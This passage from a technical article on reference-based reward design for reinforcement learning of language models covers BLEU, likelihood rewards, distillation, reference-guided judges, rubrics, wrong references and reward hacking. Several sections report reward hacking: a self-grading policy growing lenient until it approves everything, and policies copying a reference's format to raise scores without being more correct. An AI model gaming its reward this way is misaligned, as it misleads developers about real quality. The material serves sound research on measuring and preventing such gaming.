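| GRPO with the 8B reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

BLEU came within 2.4 points of the reward model for every policy and can be up to 48 times faster to compute. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by only one point, so the gain didn't come just from running GRPO. But the training prompts favored BLEU, because Chang and colleagues chose mostly writing tasks, on which it had done well. It had done poorly on mathematics, where equivalent expressions can look very different. BLEU also works less well when the reference and the outputs differ greatly in length. Embedding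 similarity, which Dou and colleagues used as a baseline, tolerates rewording better but also misses small decisive errors.

### How probable the policy finds the reference answer

A reward can also come from the policy's own probabilities. The policy writes its reasoning z, and the training code then inserts the reference answer and computes how probable the policy finds it. In VeriFree, the method in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025), the reward is

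r(x, z, y_ref) = π(y_ref | x, z)

If only one wording counts as correct, the likelihood reward equals the average reward that string matching would give if the policy answered many times after the same reasoning. Suppose the reasoning for the babysitting problem makes the policy answer "10" 80% of the time. String matching returns 1 or 0 depending on which answer the policy samples, while the likelihood reward is 0.8 every time. The likelihood reward is therefore less noisy, and it needs no verifier.

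Even when answers are short, correct reasoning can get too low a reward because the same answer can be written in different ways. If correct reasoning leads the policy to write "1/2" 60% of the time and "0.5" the rest, and the reference is "0.5", that reasoning gets a reward of only 0.4, though every answer would be right.

Long answers cause a bigger problem, because the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities. If the policy gives each token of the reference a probability of 0.9, the probability of a five-token answer is 0.59, but that of a 300-token answer is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. *RLPR* (2025) averages the token probabilities instead, which keeps the reward in a sensible range. But most tokens in a long text are easy to predict from the words just before them, which the policy is given whatever its reasoning was. Suppose good reasoning raises the probability of three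 decisive tokens from 0.1 to 0.9. In a 300-token answer, the average then rises by only 0.008, which small changes in the other 297 tokens can hide.

The reward also doesn't depend on the answer the policy would have written. For the bear story, a plan earns a high reward if it makes the words of the reference story more predictable, so a plan for a different but equally good story earns little.

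*RLPR* reports clear gains with short answers in mathematics and general reasoning across seven benchmarks. The main baseline for VeriFree is training with general-verifier, the same small model that made a policy worse in the tests by Aggarwal and colleagues. VeriFree's results are therefore weak evidence of how likelihood rewards compare with a strong verifier.

### Scoring the policy's text with the teacher's probabilities

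The teacher can instead score what the student wrote. This is called on-policy distillation, and the reward for each token is

log π_teacher(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

where y_<t is the text before that token. Added up over the whole output, these rewards give log( π_teacher(y|x) / π(y|x) ), the same log ratio that a perfect adversarial discriminator would learn. Here both models report their probabilities exactly, so there is no classifier to train or keep up to date, and every token gets its own reward. The method doesn't need reference outputs either. Discriminators such as GAD's are for teachers that return only text.

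This reward is positive for a token when the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does. The student that maximizes the reward copies the teacher, including its mistakes.

In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the method with Qwen3-4B as the student and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B as the teacher. Across four sets of competition problems, the method raised the student's average accuracy from 15.6% to 32.8%, compared with 17.3% for supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers and 56.5% for the teacher.

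Hong and colleagues also checked whether the teacher's likelihood identifies correct solutions. On a fixed set of outputs for AIME 2024 problems, its AUC was 0.35, so when a correct output was compared with an incorrect one, the incorrect one had the higher likelihood about 65% of the time. They suggest that the teacher assigns higher likelihood to fluent but flawed reasoning than to correct solutions in an unfamiliar style. The test shows that a strong model can assign high likelihood to incorrect text, but it doesn't measure the distillation reward, which also subtracts the student's log probability.

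### Judges with a reference in the prompt

Language model judges can read a reference and follow instructions about how to use it. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares several prompts for choosing the better of two outputs. Its RefEval prompt presents the reference as effective and factually correct. The judge has to check facts against the reference, consider how closely each output matches it, and mark down material that goes beyond it.

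With a second prompt, RefMatch, the judge only has to "determine which output demonstrates closer similarity to the reference", in meaning and style. POLAR uses a trained network to make a similar judgment.

Eleven open models served as judges on five sets of human preferences, with references from GPT-4o:

| Prompt | Average agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues' prompt without a reference | 73.7% |
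| Two earlier prompts that include a reference with little guidance | 74.0% and 74.8% |
| RefMatch | 77.7% |
| RefEval | 79.1% |

Giving the judge a reference without saying how to use it barely helped. Asking the judge only about similarity to the reference gave about three quarters of RefEval's gain, so resemblance to a strong model's answer is a fairly good indicator of quality. Weak judges benefited most. RefEval raised Mistral-7B from 61.2% to 69.6%, but Llama-3.1-70B only from 85.6% to 85.9%.

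For the training test, DeepSeek-V3 wrote references for 60,000 prompts, for about $40 in total. The researchers fine-tuned two models on these references. Each model then wrote five outputs per prompt and judged all ten pairs itself. Direct Preference Optimization then trained each model to prefer its best output to its worst. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, corrected for length, and on Arena-Hard.

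| What chose the best and worst outputs | Llama-3-8B: AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B: Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B: AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (supervised fine-tuning only) | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| ROUGE, a word-overlap measure | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| BERTScore, an embedding measure | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| The model itself, without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
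| The model itself, with RefEval | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| ArmoRM, a trained reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Self-judgement accounts for most of the gain over supervised fine-tuning on all four measures, and the reference adds another 2.3 to 5.6 points. On AlpacaEval, for example, Llama gained 13.6 points by judging its own outputs and 5.6 more by seeing references. The total matched the result from a reward model of about the same size trained on preference data. These runs used RefEval, so they don't show how well a policy would learn from similarity alone.

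References helped both models a lot with coding and mathematics. On creative tasks, they helped Llama considerably but Qwen much less. This fits the main weakness of RefEval, which is that it tells the judge to discourage anything the reference doesn't contain. That instruction helps the judge catch padding and invented facts, but a story could also lose marks for a good subplot that isn't in the reference.

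### Rubrics from the gap between teacher and student

A single verdict on a whole answer can hide what the answer lacks. Hong and colleagues turn references into a list of criteria, or rubric, and mark each one separately. For every prompt, a language model reads four answers from the teacher and eight from the student. It then writes between 4 and 12 criteria that describe what the teacher's answers have and the student's lack, with a weight for each. A verifier model checks every student answer against every criterion without seeing the teacher's answers, and the reward is the weighted pass rate:

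r = Σ wₖvₖ / Σ wₖ

where wₖ is a criterion's weight and vₖ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.

In one example, the problem asks whether an expression can be divisible by 2024, which it can't because it is always odd. One student answer had the correct factorisation but no general proof, and it met criteria worth 17 of the 22 points (0.77). Another had an invented derivation and a guessed number, and it got 5 points (0.23). An ordinary judge gave the two answers 0.70 and 0.55.

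A criterion that all eight answers pass, or all eight fail, adds nothing to GRPO's advantages, so the rubric has to test for the mistakes the student currently makes. Using several teacher answers makes the rubric less likely to require one teacher's method and penalise valid alternatives.

With the same student and teacher as in the distillation test, rubrics raised average accuracy to 45.9%, while the log ratio reached 32.8%. Rubrics also matched the log ratio's best AIME 2024 score in 5.5 hours, compared with 34.4 hours for the log ratio. On the fixed AIME outputs, the rubric score had an AUC of 0.90 for correctness.

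The teacher also wrote the rubrics and did the marking, so the student benefited from the teacher's ability to recognise a correct solution, which the log ratio doesn't use. This result therefore doesn't mean that text carries more information than probabilities. A second experiment, with GPT-5.2-chat as the teacher, suggests that the ability to recognise correct solutions matters most. The student's AIME 2024 accuracy rose from 24.2% to 65.0% with rubrics and to 62.5% with an ordinary judge's score, but only to 27.5% with GAD's discriminator, which learns from the teacher's text alone. All these problems have known answers, but neither of the main comparisons includes the obvious alternative of a plain answer check.

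For some prompts, the criteria need no reference. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn the prompt into a checklist, and the reward is the share of items that the answer satisfies. If the prompt asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", an answer that meets two of these requirements earns 2/3. Averaging over K items reduces noise, since the variance is at most 1/(4K) if the verifier's errors are independent. The drawback is that incomplete answers also earn a reward.

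Dash and colleagues also show that a policy that grades its own responses during training can raise its reward by grading more leniently, until it outputs "yes" for everything. In a run without protection against this, the model's accuracy on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. Shi and colleagues' self-judging models avoided this problem because they made all their judgements before preference training began.

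### When a judge can do without the reference

References make judges more accurate but, as with POLAR, a more accurate judge doesn't always produce a better policy. Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check with rules. Their judges were language models that reasoned about one output at a time and then scored it, with or without the reference answer. The table shows the policy's average score on five sets of competition problems, which was 35.2 before training.

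| Scorer | Without the reference answer | With the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three scalar reward models | 36.1 | – |
| math-verify | – | 35.7 |
| general-verifier | – | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as judge | 38.8 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-32B as judge | 41.9 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-32B after training as a judge | 43.4 | 43.2 |

Reasoning before scoring helped far more than the reference did. Giving the 32-billion-parameter judge the reference raised its accuracy by 16 points before the judge was trained and by 10 points afterwards, but the policies trained with and without the reference were about equally good. GRPO averages over many groups of samples, so a judge's random mistakes may largely cancel out. The reference led to a better policy only with the smallest judge.

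Another comparison came out even closer. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used a judge built on a 27-billion-parameter model. It reads a problem and an answer, and returns a probability that the final answer is correct, without generating any text. The researchers ask the question with the two options in both orders and average the results, which removes a bias towards one position. They then adjust the probability p with two fitted numbers, a and b:

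r = σ( a · log( p/(1 − p) ) + b )

The fit used 1,024 labelled answers from other models and was not updated afterwards. The goal of this step, called calibration, is for about 80% of answers scored at 0.8 to be correct.

Each run trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps on 5,584 problems from the MATH dataset, and only the reward differed between runs. MATH500 is a set of 500 held-out problems.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 |
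|---|---|
| None (the policy before training) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Token probabilities of the same 27B model, calibrated the same way, no reference answers | 75.5% |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge, which adds a trained output layer to that model, no reference answers | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The 95% interval for the difference between the last two rows runs from −1.75 to 1.5 points, so any advantage of the answer key on these problems is small. The gap between the two judges isn't statistically significant either. A strong judge therefore matters, but the experiment doesn't establish that this design matters. It covers only one policy, with one run per reward. The researchers' company, FuturixAI, also built the judge.

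The reference answer was unnecessary here because the judge could usually identify correct answers without it. The judge was about 15 times the size of the policy, and the problems were easy enough for it to solve. On 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed, a version of the reward that also gave credit for correct steps brought accuracy to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for the answer key. That difference could be noise, but the judge's probabilities had clearly become too high, averaging 28% when only 17% of answers were correct. In separate tests on code, answers that the judge rated above 90% were correct only 74% of the time, since reading a program doesn't reveal every input on which it fails.

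References are therefore most valuable when they contain something the judge can't work out, such as the answer to a problem beyond its ability, a fact it never learned, or a choice the prompt leaves open. For example, no judge can infer from the bear prompt alone that a developer wants plain stories for reading aloud. A reference story can show this, and so can an explicit instruction to the judge, if the developer can put the preference into words.

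### What each method needs

Developers can use different scorers for different tasks. In *RLAR*, by Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), a GPT-5 agent picks a scoring tool for each prompt, and writes a checking program or downloads a reward model if none is suitable. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's average across mathematics, code, translation and chat from 37.8 to 41.7, while using a single Skywork reward model for all four lowered it to 23.5. Matching scorers to tasks by hand doesn't always help. The researchers' own assignment raised Qwen3-8B's average from 29.1 to 44.4 but lowered Llama's to 33.6.

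The table compares the methods, with POLAR added for reference.

| Method | What it needs | Cost per sample | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | A known answer in a predictable form | Almost nothing | Numbers, multiple choice, simple formulas |
| Verifier model | A known answer and a model that recognises equivalent forms | One call to a small or medium-sized model | Complex formulas, short factual answers |
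| Word overlap | One or more good references of similar length | Almost nothing | Translation, general writing; poor for mathematics |
| Likelihood of the reference answer | A short reference answer | One pass of the policy over that answer | Reasoning tasks with short answers in one standard form |
| Teacher–student log ratio | A teacher that reveals token probabilities, usually with the same vocabulary as the student | One pass of the teacher over the sample | Any task the teacher does well |
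| Judge with a reference | A good reference and clear instructions for using it | One written judgement, or several for pairwise comparison | Open-ended requests, hard-to-check answers, weak judges |
| Rubric from teacher and student outputs | Several teacher answers and a capable model to write and apply criteria | A check of 4 to 12 criteria, plus a share of the cost of writing them | Multi-step reasoning, answers with several separate requirements |
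| Calibrated judge without a reference | A strong judge and about 100 to 1,000 labelled answers | Two passes of the judge, with no text generated | Problems that the judge can assess by itself |
| POLAR | A reference for every prompt and the released reward model | One pass of a 1.8B or 7B model | Open-ended requests, and questions with a reference solution |

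## Choosing the reference outputs

Comparing an output with a reference is useful only if good outputs are more likely than bad ones to match it. In the babysitting problem, an answer is correct exactly when it matches the reference, 10, but a good bear story can differ from its reference in almost every sentence.

Suppose half of a policy's outputs are good, the prompt has K equally common good answers, the reference is one of them, and no bad output matches it. An output that matches is then certainly good. The chance that an output is good even though it doesn't match is

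(1 − 1/K) / (2 − 1/K)

This is zero when K is 1, 33% when K is 2, and 47% when K is 10. When there are many acceptable answers, a mismatch is almost no evidence of a fault. Partial resemblance can still be informative, but a scorer that treats every difference as a mistake will often be wrong.

### One acceptable answer or many

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked a language model judge to find errors and varied only the material they showed it. One test used news summaries from FRANK, a dataset that labels each sentence as accurate or not and has a human-written reference summary for every article. Another used HaluEval, where each question has one correct answer. They scored the judge by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items it flags and the share of sound items it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5.

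| Extra material the judge saw | News summaries | Single-answer questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Reference | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source text | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Source text and reference | 0.618 | 0.903 |

When the judge checked summaries for errors, showing it a reference summary made it flag more correct sentences. It wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences when it saw only the article, 70% when it saw both the article and the reference, and 85% when it saw only the reference. This is probably because a reference summary leaves out most of the article, so the judge finds no support in it for accurate sentences about the omitted details.

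The gain on single-answer questions is real but somewhat overstated. A correct answer largely repeats the reference, so it is easy to recognise. The judge caught 88% of wrong answers with the reference and 85% with the source text. The starting score of 0.645 was also unusually low. In a related test, hiding the question raised balanced accuracy by 0.145, perhaps because the question had led the judge to guess an answer and mark down anything else.

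The summary result comes from one dataset and one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study also counted a sentence as flagged if any of three runs flagged it, which inflates false alarms. And a reward has to rank outputs, which is easier than labelling every sentence. When Shi and colleagues had judges choose the better of two summaries, the judges agreed with people 74.5% of the time with their RefEval prompt and a reference, and 71.0% without a reference. If a judge wrongly penalises both summaries for differing from the reference, the penalties can cancel, but not when one summary happens to pick the same facts as the reference. For tasks based on a document, developers should therefore show the judge the document, and add a reference only after testing that it helps.

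### Wrong references in training

Even when a question has only one correct answer, the reference may be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database-query examples.

The damage from a wrong reference depends on whether the policy can produce the same wrong answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) formalizes this distinction. If no sample matches the wrong reference, a strict verifier gives every sample zero and GRPO makes no update, so the prompt is wasted but does no harm. If some samples match, training makes that mistake more common. A graded score, such as POLAR's or a judge's rating, offers less protection, because some samples will nearly always score higher than others even when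 none matches.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested the harm of using a model's own wrong answers as references. The average training reward was 149% higher than with correct references, because the model already tended to give the wrong answers. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, accuracy on MATH500 fell by 9.0 points when every reference was wrong.

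A rising reward does not show that the references are right. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced varying shares of the references with the model's most common wrong answer. For most models, more wrong references meant lower training rewards. But for Llama on mathematics problems, the reward curves were nearly identical whatever share of the references was replaced, so a developer could not have detected the wrong references from the curves.

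### Judges that disregard the reference

A judge that knows the right answer may ignore a wrong reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens by taking questions with known answers and replacing each reference with a wrong one. A random swap used another answer of the same type, so the reference for a question about a goalkeeper might name someone who never played football. A plausible swap used a believable mistake written by GPT-5.

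For each question, the judge graded two candidates, one that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the replacement. It was instructed to grade each candidate by the reference in the prompt, so a judge that followed the instructions would do equally well with either reference. The table shows accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions with some of the largest drops.

| Judge | Random swap: original reference | Random swap: wrong reference | Plausible swap: original reference | Plausible swap: wrong reference |
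|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning mode | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

A judge that rejected every candidate would score 50%. Llama scored 36.2%, so it also accepted many answers that contradicted the reference. The drop nearly disappeared when the replacement was the judge's own mistaken answer to the question, which suggests that a conflict with the judge's knowledge causes the drop. The drop was also larger when the replacement was a famous person than an obscure one, and larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly.

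Prompting helped only in part. For GPT-4o with random swaps on SciQ, a firmer instruction reduced the drop from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66.2. With plausible swaps, which are closer to the mistakes in real datasets, the request for reasoning reduced the drop on all four datasets, in one case from 10.9 points to 2.3.

Lee and colleagues' results suggest that this is not a fundamental limitation of language model judges, though they call it one. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in any test, and reasoning mode removed most of Qwen's drop. The problem still matters for training, because a run may need millions of judgements, which gives developers reason to choose a small, cheap judge.

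A judge that ignores a wrong reference can train the policy correctly, for example by rewarding the correct answer of 10 when the reference says that the babysitter earned $12. But the developer can't rely on this, because the judge will tend to override mistakes about familiar facts and follow mistakes about obscure ones, which people are also least likely to notice. The reference may also differ from common knowledge on purpose, because a fact has changed since the judge was trained or because the task follows a company's own policy. A judge that relies on its own knowledge then penalises the answer the developer wants.

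Looking for conflicts before training is safer. A strong model can answer each prompt without seeing the reference, and a person can check the cases where its answer disagrees with the reference. This catches many wrong references and keeps the reward predictable.

### References that the judge writes itself

A judge can also answer the prompt first and use its own answer as the reference. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with eleven models, which marked answers from generally weaker models as correct or incorrect. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the method beat ordinary step-by-step judging only for judges that answered more than about half the questions correctly themselves. Lin and colleagues expect the threshold to differ on other datasets.

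If a judge writes its own reference and gets the answer wrong, it may reject a correct output for not matching or accept an output that makes the same mistake. With a self-written reference, a judge's success at marking answers to a question also depended much more on whether it could answer that question itself. The correlation between the two rose by about 0.35 on average.

Lin and colleagues see this as an advantage because a developer can then choose a judge by how well it answers questions. It is less desirable in reinforcement learning, because the judge compares every sample for a prompt with the same wrong answer. The resulting errors are all in the same direction, so GRPO can't average them out as it can random errors. They also occur on the hardest prompts, where the policy most needs guidance.

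A reference that the judge writes itself contains no knowledge the judge lacked, so large gains would be surprising. Shi and colleagues tested eleven judges, which agreed with people 72.3% of the time with a basic prompt, 73.3% when they wrote their own references, and 74.0% with references from GPT-4o in the same format.

### Who should write the references

Strong models write most of the references in this field because their answers are cheap. At the price Shi and colleagues paid for DeepSeek-V3's answers, the 1.25 million references in the POLAR runs would cost about $830. Reasoning models such as o1 cost far more per answer. A person who spent five minutes on each reference would need more than 100,000 hours to write the same number.

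References from a stronger model work better, but how much better depends on their purpose. Shi and colleagues repeated their training of Llama-3-8B with references from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model than DeepSeek-V3.

| Stage of training | DeepSeek-V3: AlpacaEval | DeepSeek-V3: Arena-Hard | GPT-4o-mini: AlpacaEval | GPT-4o-mini: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 28.7 | 40.7 |
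| Then self-judging without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 42.6 | 41.7 |
| Then self-judging with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 44.4 | 58.3 |

On AlpacaEval, the result was 25 points lower with the weaker author in the copying stage, before any judging. In the judging stage, seeing the references added 5.6 and 4.9 points with the stronger author, and 1.8 and 16.6 with the weaker one. These uneven gains don't show that a judge needs references from the strongest available model. A judge can benefit somewhat even from references written by a model weaker than itself. In another test, references from the 7-billion-parameter Tulu-2 raised the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter judge from 80.3% to 83.4%.

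People may be most useful for editing references that a model has written. Shi and colleagues had people correct some of GPT-4o's references for LLMBar-Adversarial, a test built to mislead judges, and the corrections improved every frontier judge they tried. Human effort is also worthwhile when the target policy is a particular person or organisation, since a general-purpose model can't reproduce a house style without examples of it.

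### One reference or several

Suppose plain and lyrical bear stories are equally good, and the only reference is plain. A simple similarity scorer gives 3 points for matching the reference's style and 2 points for matching its events. The policy writes four stories, two of which leave out the bear's return home.

| Story | Score with plain reference | Score with lyrical reference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
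| Plain, complete | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Lyrical, complete | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Plain, no return home | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Lyrical, no return home | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

With the plain reference alone, the complete lyrical story ranks below the incomplete plain one, which ignores part of the prompt. The GRPO advantages, from top to bottom, are 1.39, −0.28, 0.28 and −1.39, so training would make the complete lyrical story less likely and the incomplete plain one more likely. At the KL-penalised optimum with β at 1, the odds of the complete plain story against the complete lyrical one rise by a factor of e³, about 20, although readers like both equally.

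Adding a complete lyrical story as a second reference and averaging the scores fixes the ranking. The advantages become 1, 1, −1 and −1. The two good stories have equal rewards, so the optimal policy preserves their relative odds under the initial policy.

Developers usually won't know in advance which kinds of good answer exist, so they have to sample references and hope the sample covers them. If half of the target policy's stories are lyrical, a reward model that uses one random reference will rank the incomplete plain story above the good lyrical one half the time. Averaging over more random references reduces this to 25% with two, 12.5% with three and about 3% with five.

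More generally, the choice of references adds noise to a candidate's score. If one reference gives a variance of σ², the average over n references has a variance of

σ² · ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/n )

where ρ is the correlation between the scores that two references give the same candidate. With independent references, ρ is zero and four references cut the variance to a quarter. With ρ at 0.6, four references remove only 30% of it, and no number can remove more than 40%. Several samples from one model are likely to share its habits, so references from different models or writers should help more.

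Averaging can also favour a compromise. If a half-lyrical story scored 4 against each reference, its average of 4 would beat both good stories, even if readers disliked the mixture. Using the highest score instead would avoid this, since the good stories would each get 5. But any output that resembled one bad reference could then get full marks, whereas in an average over five references the bad one would have only a fifth of the weight.

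The benefit of extra references varies by task. *LLM-Based Multi-Reference Evaluation for Efficient and Robust Assessment of Phrase Break Annotations* (2026) covers the placement of pauses in a sentence, where several choices can sound natural. Evaluation with a single reference rejected many valid alternatives. Using several references brought the results closer to human judgments, with the largest improvement for annotations that people had rated acceptable.

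Shi and colleagues found much smaller gains for judges that compare chatbot answers. Repeating the judgement with references from different models and taking a majority vote raised agreement with people from 78.2% to 78.9%. Putting three references into one prompt did worse than using one reference, with agreement of 76.2% or 74.8% depending on the instructions.

*RevisEval* (2024) adapts the reference to the response being scored, so a lyrical story could be compared with a lyrical reference. This raised accuracy by one to two points on MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human preferences. In reinforcement learning, though, this method would require a new reference for every sample. The samples in a group would no longer share a standard, so differences in their scores could come from the references rather than the samples.

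Dou and colleagues suggest that using several references per prompt could reduce the variance of POLAR's reward, particularly on open-ended tasks, but their published runs used one. POLAR accepts only one reference at a time, so scoring 16 samples against four references would take 64 passes through the reward model instead of 16.

### Borrowing references from other prompts

Dou and colleagues also suggest a way to use fewer references. In early tests, POLAR could give correct outputs higher scores even when the reference answered a different prompt with a similar reasoning structure. They call this finding preliminary, give no figures, and leave systematic testing to future work.

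Borrowing a reference from a similar prompt is plausible for some purposes. A worked solution to one rate-of-pay problem shows the method and layout that a solution to the babysitting problem should have. But it doesn't contain the answer, 10, which is the information that makes references most useful on hard problems, so the reward model has to work out whether the policy's arithmetic is right. The borrowed solution could also mislead a scorer that gives credit for matching numbers. Borrowing seems better suited to style, where one plain story could show what a developer wants from many story prompts.

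### Which part to compare

Choosing which parts of an output to compare is as important as choosing the reference, because most outputs contain some parts that have to match and others that can vary. A mathematics solution must reach a particular answer but can get there in several ways. The bear story must include the beach, the seal and the return home, but it can be told in any style.

If only the final answer matters, a verifier should compare only the final answers. This lets the policy use any method, but it also rewards correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. Comparing full trajectories can detect such faults if the reference shows its reasoning. If it doesn't, a similarity score may penalise the policy for showing sound work, as POLAR's strawberry scores did. The developer can avoid this by removing the reasoning from both texts or by using a reference that includes the kind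 of reasoning they want.

For open-ended tasks, developers can compare outputs with selected parts of the reference. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), a language model extracts points of content and style from each reference before training, and rules then check the policy's outputs for them. For the bear story, the content points could be the three required events, and the developer could leave out style points unless they want a particular style. A lyrical story would then not be penalised for differing from a plain reference. But if the extracted points also include the seal's name or the colour of the bear's hat, the scorer will again penalise good stories for harmless differences.

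## Reward hacking and the limit set by the reference

A well-chosen reference shows the scorer what a good output looks like, but a policy may still raise its score without getting better at the task, which is called reward hacking. POLAR's developers say that their reward model significantly reduces it. Relative rewards may also limit improvement, because a policy rewarded for resembling a target may not earn more by surpassing it.

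### When the score rises and quality falls

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the classic measurement of reward hacking in 2022. They used a fixed reward model, whose score they called the gold reward, as a stand-in for human judgement, and optimised against proxy reward models trained on that model's choices. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the gold reward first rose with √K, where K is the KL divergence from the initial policy, then stalled or fell as optimisation continued.

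Aouad and colleagues ran a larger version of the experiment to measure how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward and labelled up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled 8,192 outputs from a fixed policy and picked the one with the highest proxy score from groups of increasing size, where a larger group means stronger optimisation. The best gold reward at any group size grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

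They also prove a bound on the gain of any policy that knows about quality only through M comparisons:

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the spread of gold rewards, and p is the share of all possible outputs that are relevant to one prompt. If p is 1% and there are 150,000 comparisons, the logarithm is about 8. Moving the policy past K = 8 then can't raise the bound and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Picking the best of 8,192 outputs already gives a K of about 8.

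This is the most careful recent measurement, but it reweights or selects the outputs of a fixed policy instead of training one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows the same pattern in a real training run, with a rubric as the proxy. On a medical task, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had declined by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On a science task, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. Fu and colleagues saw a more extreme collapse, to a win rate of 0.1%, with a raw reward model score.

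An imperfect proxy doesn't always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every reward does no harm. Errors matter when they affect the outputs that optimisation favours. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) studied this by placing errors in different parts of the quality range. A proxy that was wrong about the best outputs looked acceptable at small KL divergence, but the win rate collapsed as the divergence grew. A proxy that ranked only the top 10% correctly came close to the best achievable win rate at moderate divergence.

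### What a reference protects against

These results suggest why a reference could help. An absolute reward model has to infer what the best outputs for a new prompt look like, and its errors there do the most damage. A good reference is an example of such an output. It also adds information that the bound by Aouad and colleagues doesn't account for, because their policy learns about quality only from the comparisons.

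If the score peaks at the reference, a policy can't raise it indefinitely by adding length, praise or technical jargon, because at some point these additions make the output less like the reference and the score falls. POLAR's three published examples are consistent with this. In each, an exact copy of the reference scores highest, at least two points above any other candidate.

POLAR's design doesn't guarantee that the score peaks at the reference, however. Its final layer can output any number, and its training losses constrain only the differences between scores, so some strange, untested text could score higher than a copy of the reference. The ideal pre-training score doesn't peak at the reference either, since it rewards a policy for exaggerating whatever distinguishes the target from the pool.

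On a new prompt, the policy hasn't seen the reference, but it can still match features that references share, such as their length, layout and tone. Matching them raises the score whether or not the content is right. In the strawberry example with the longer reference, going through the letters, as the reference does, raises the score of a correct answer by 4.7 points and that of a wrong answer by 2.4. A policy that writes short answers and is right half the time would therefore gain 3.5 points on average by adopting the reference's format, but only 2.1 by keeping its own format and becoming right every time.

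*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a case of this kind from work on prompt optimisation. One change to a prompt raised a measure of "rationale alignment" from 23.1% to 80.0% by mimicking vocabulary, but did not make the model more precise at identifying defects.

One way to detect such gains is to rephrase the policy's outputs and score them again. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which rephrasing removed 43% of the reward gained in training, using a process reward model, which grades individual reasoning steps. With a reference-based scorer, the test needs a control, because rewording also lowered the score of a correct strawberry answer by two points. The score would have to drop more for the trained policy's outputs than for outputs that people know to be good.

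### What POLAR's developers measured

Showing that POLAR reduces reward hacking would require tracking its score and an independent measure of quality throughout training, and doing the same for an ordinary reward model. Dou and colleagues report their training results as benchmark scores after one pass through the prompts. Because these scores are independent of POLAR's, they rule out a collapse like the one in Fu and colleagues' experiment, at least for runs of this length.

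But the ordinary reward models didn't cause a general collapse either. Across four policies and five such models, the largest drop in the 20-benchmark average was 0.2 points. If none of the runs went far enough for average quality to start falling, they can't show that POLAR would delay the decline.

The best evidence for the developers' statement comes from scores on particular skills. Training with InternLM2-Reward-20B lowered Llama-3.1-8B's coding score from 70.7 to 58.6, while training with POLAR-7B raised it to 72.1. The 12-point drop came alongside better chat scores, so it could well be reward hacking. The reward model may instead have been poor at judging code, or the policy may have forgotten skills that its new prompts didn't exercise. The statement is therefore plausible, but these experiments don't establish it.

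### Near-empty answers that pass

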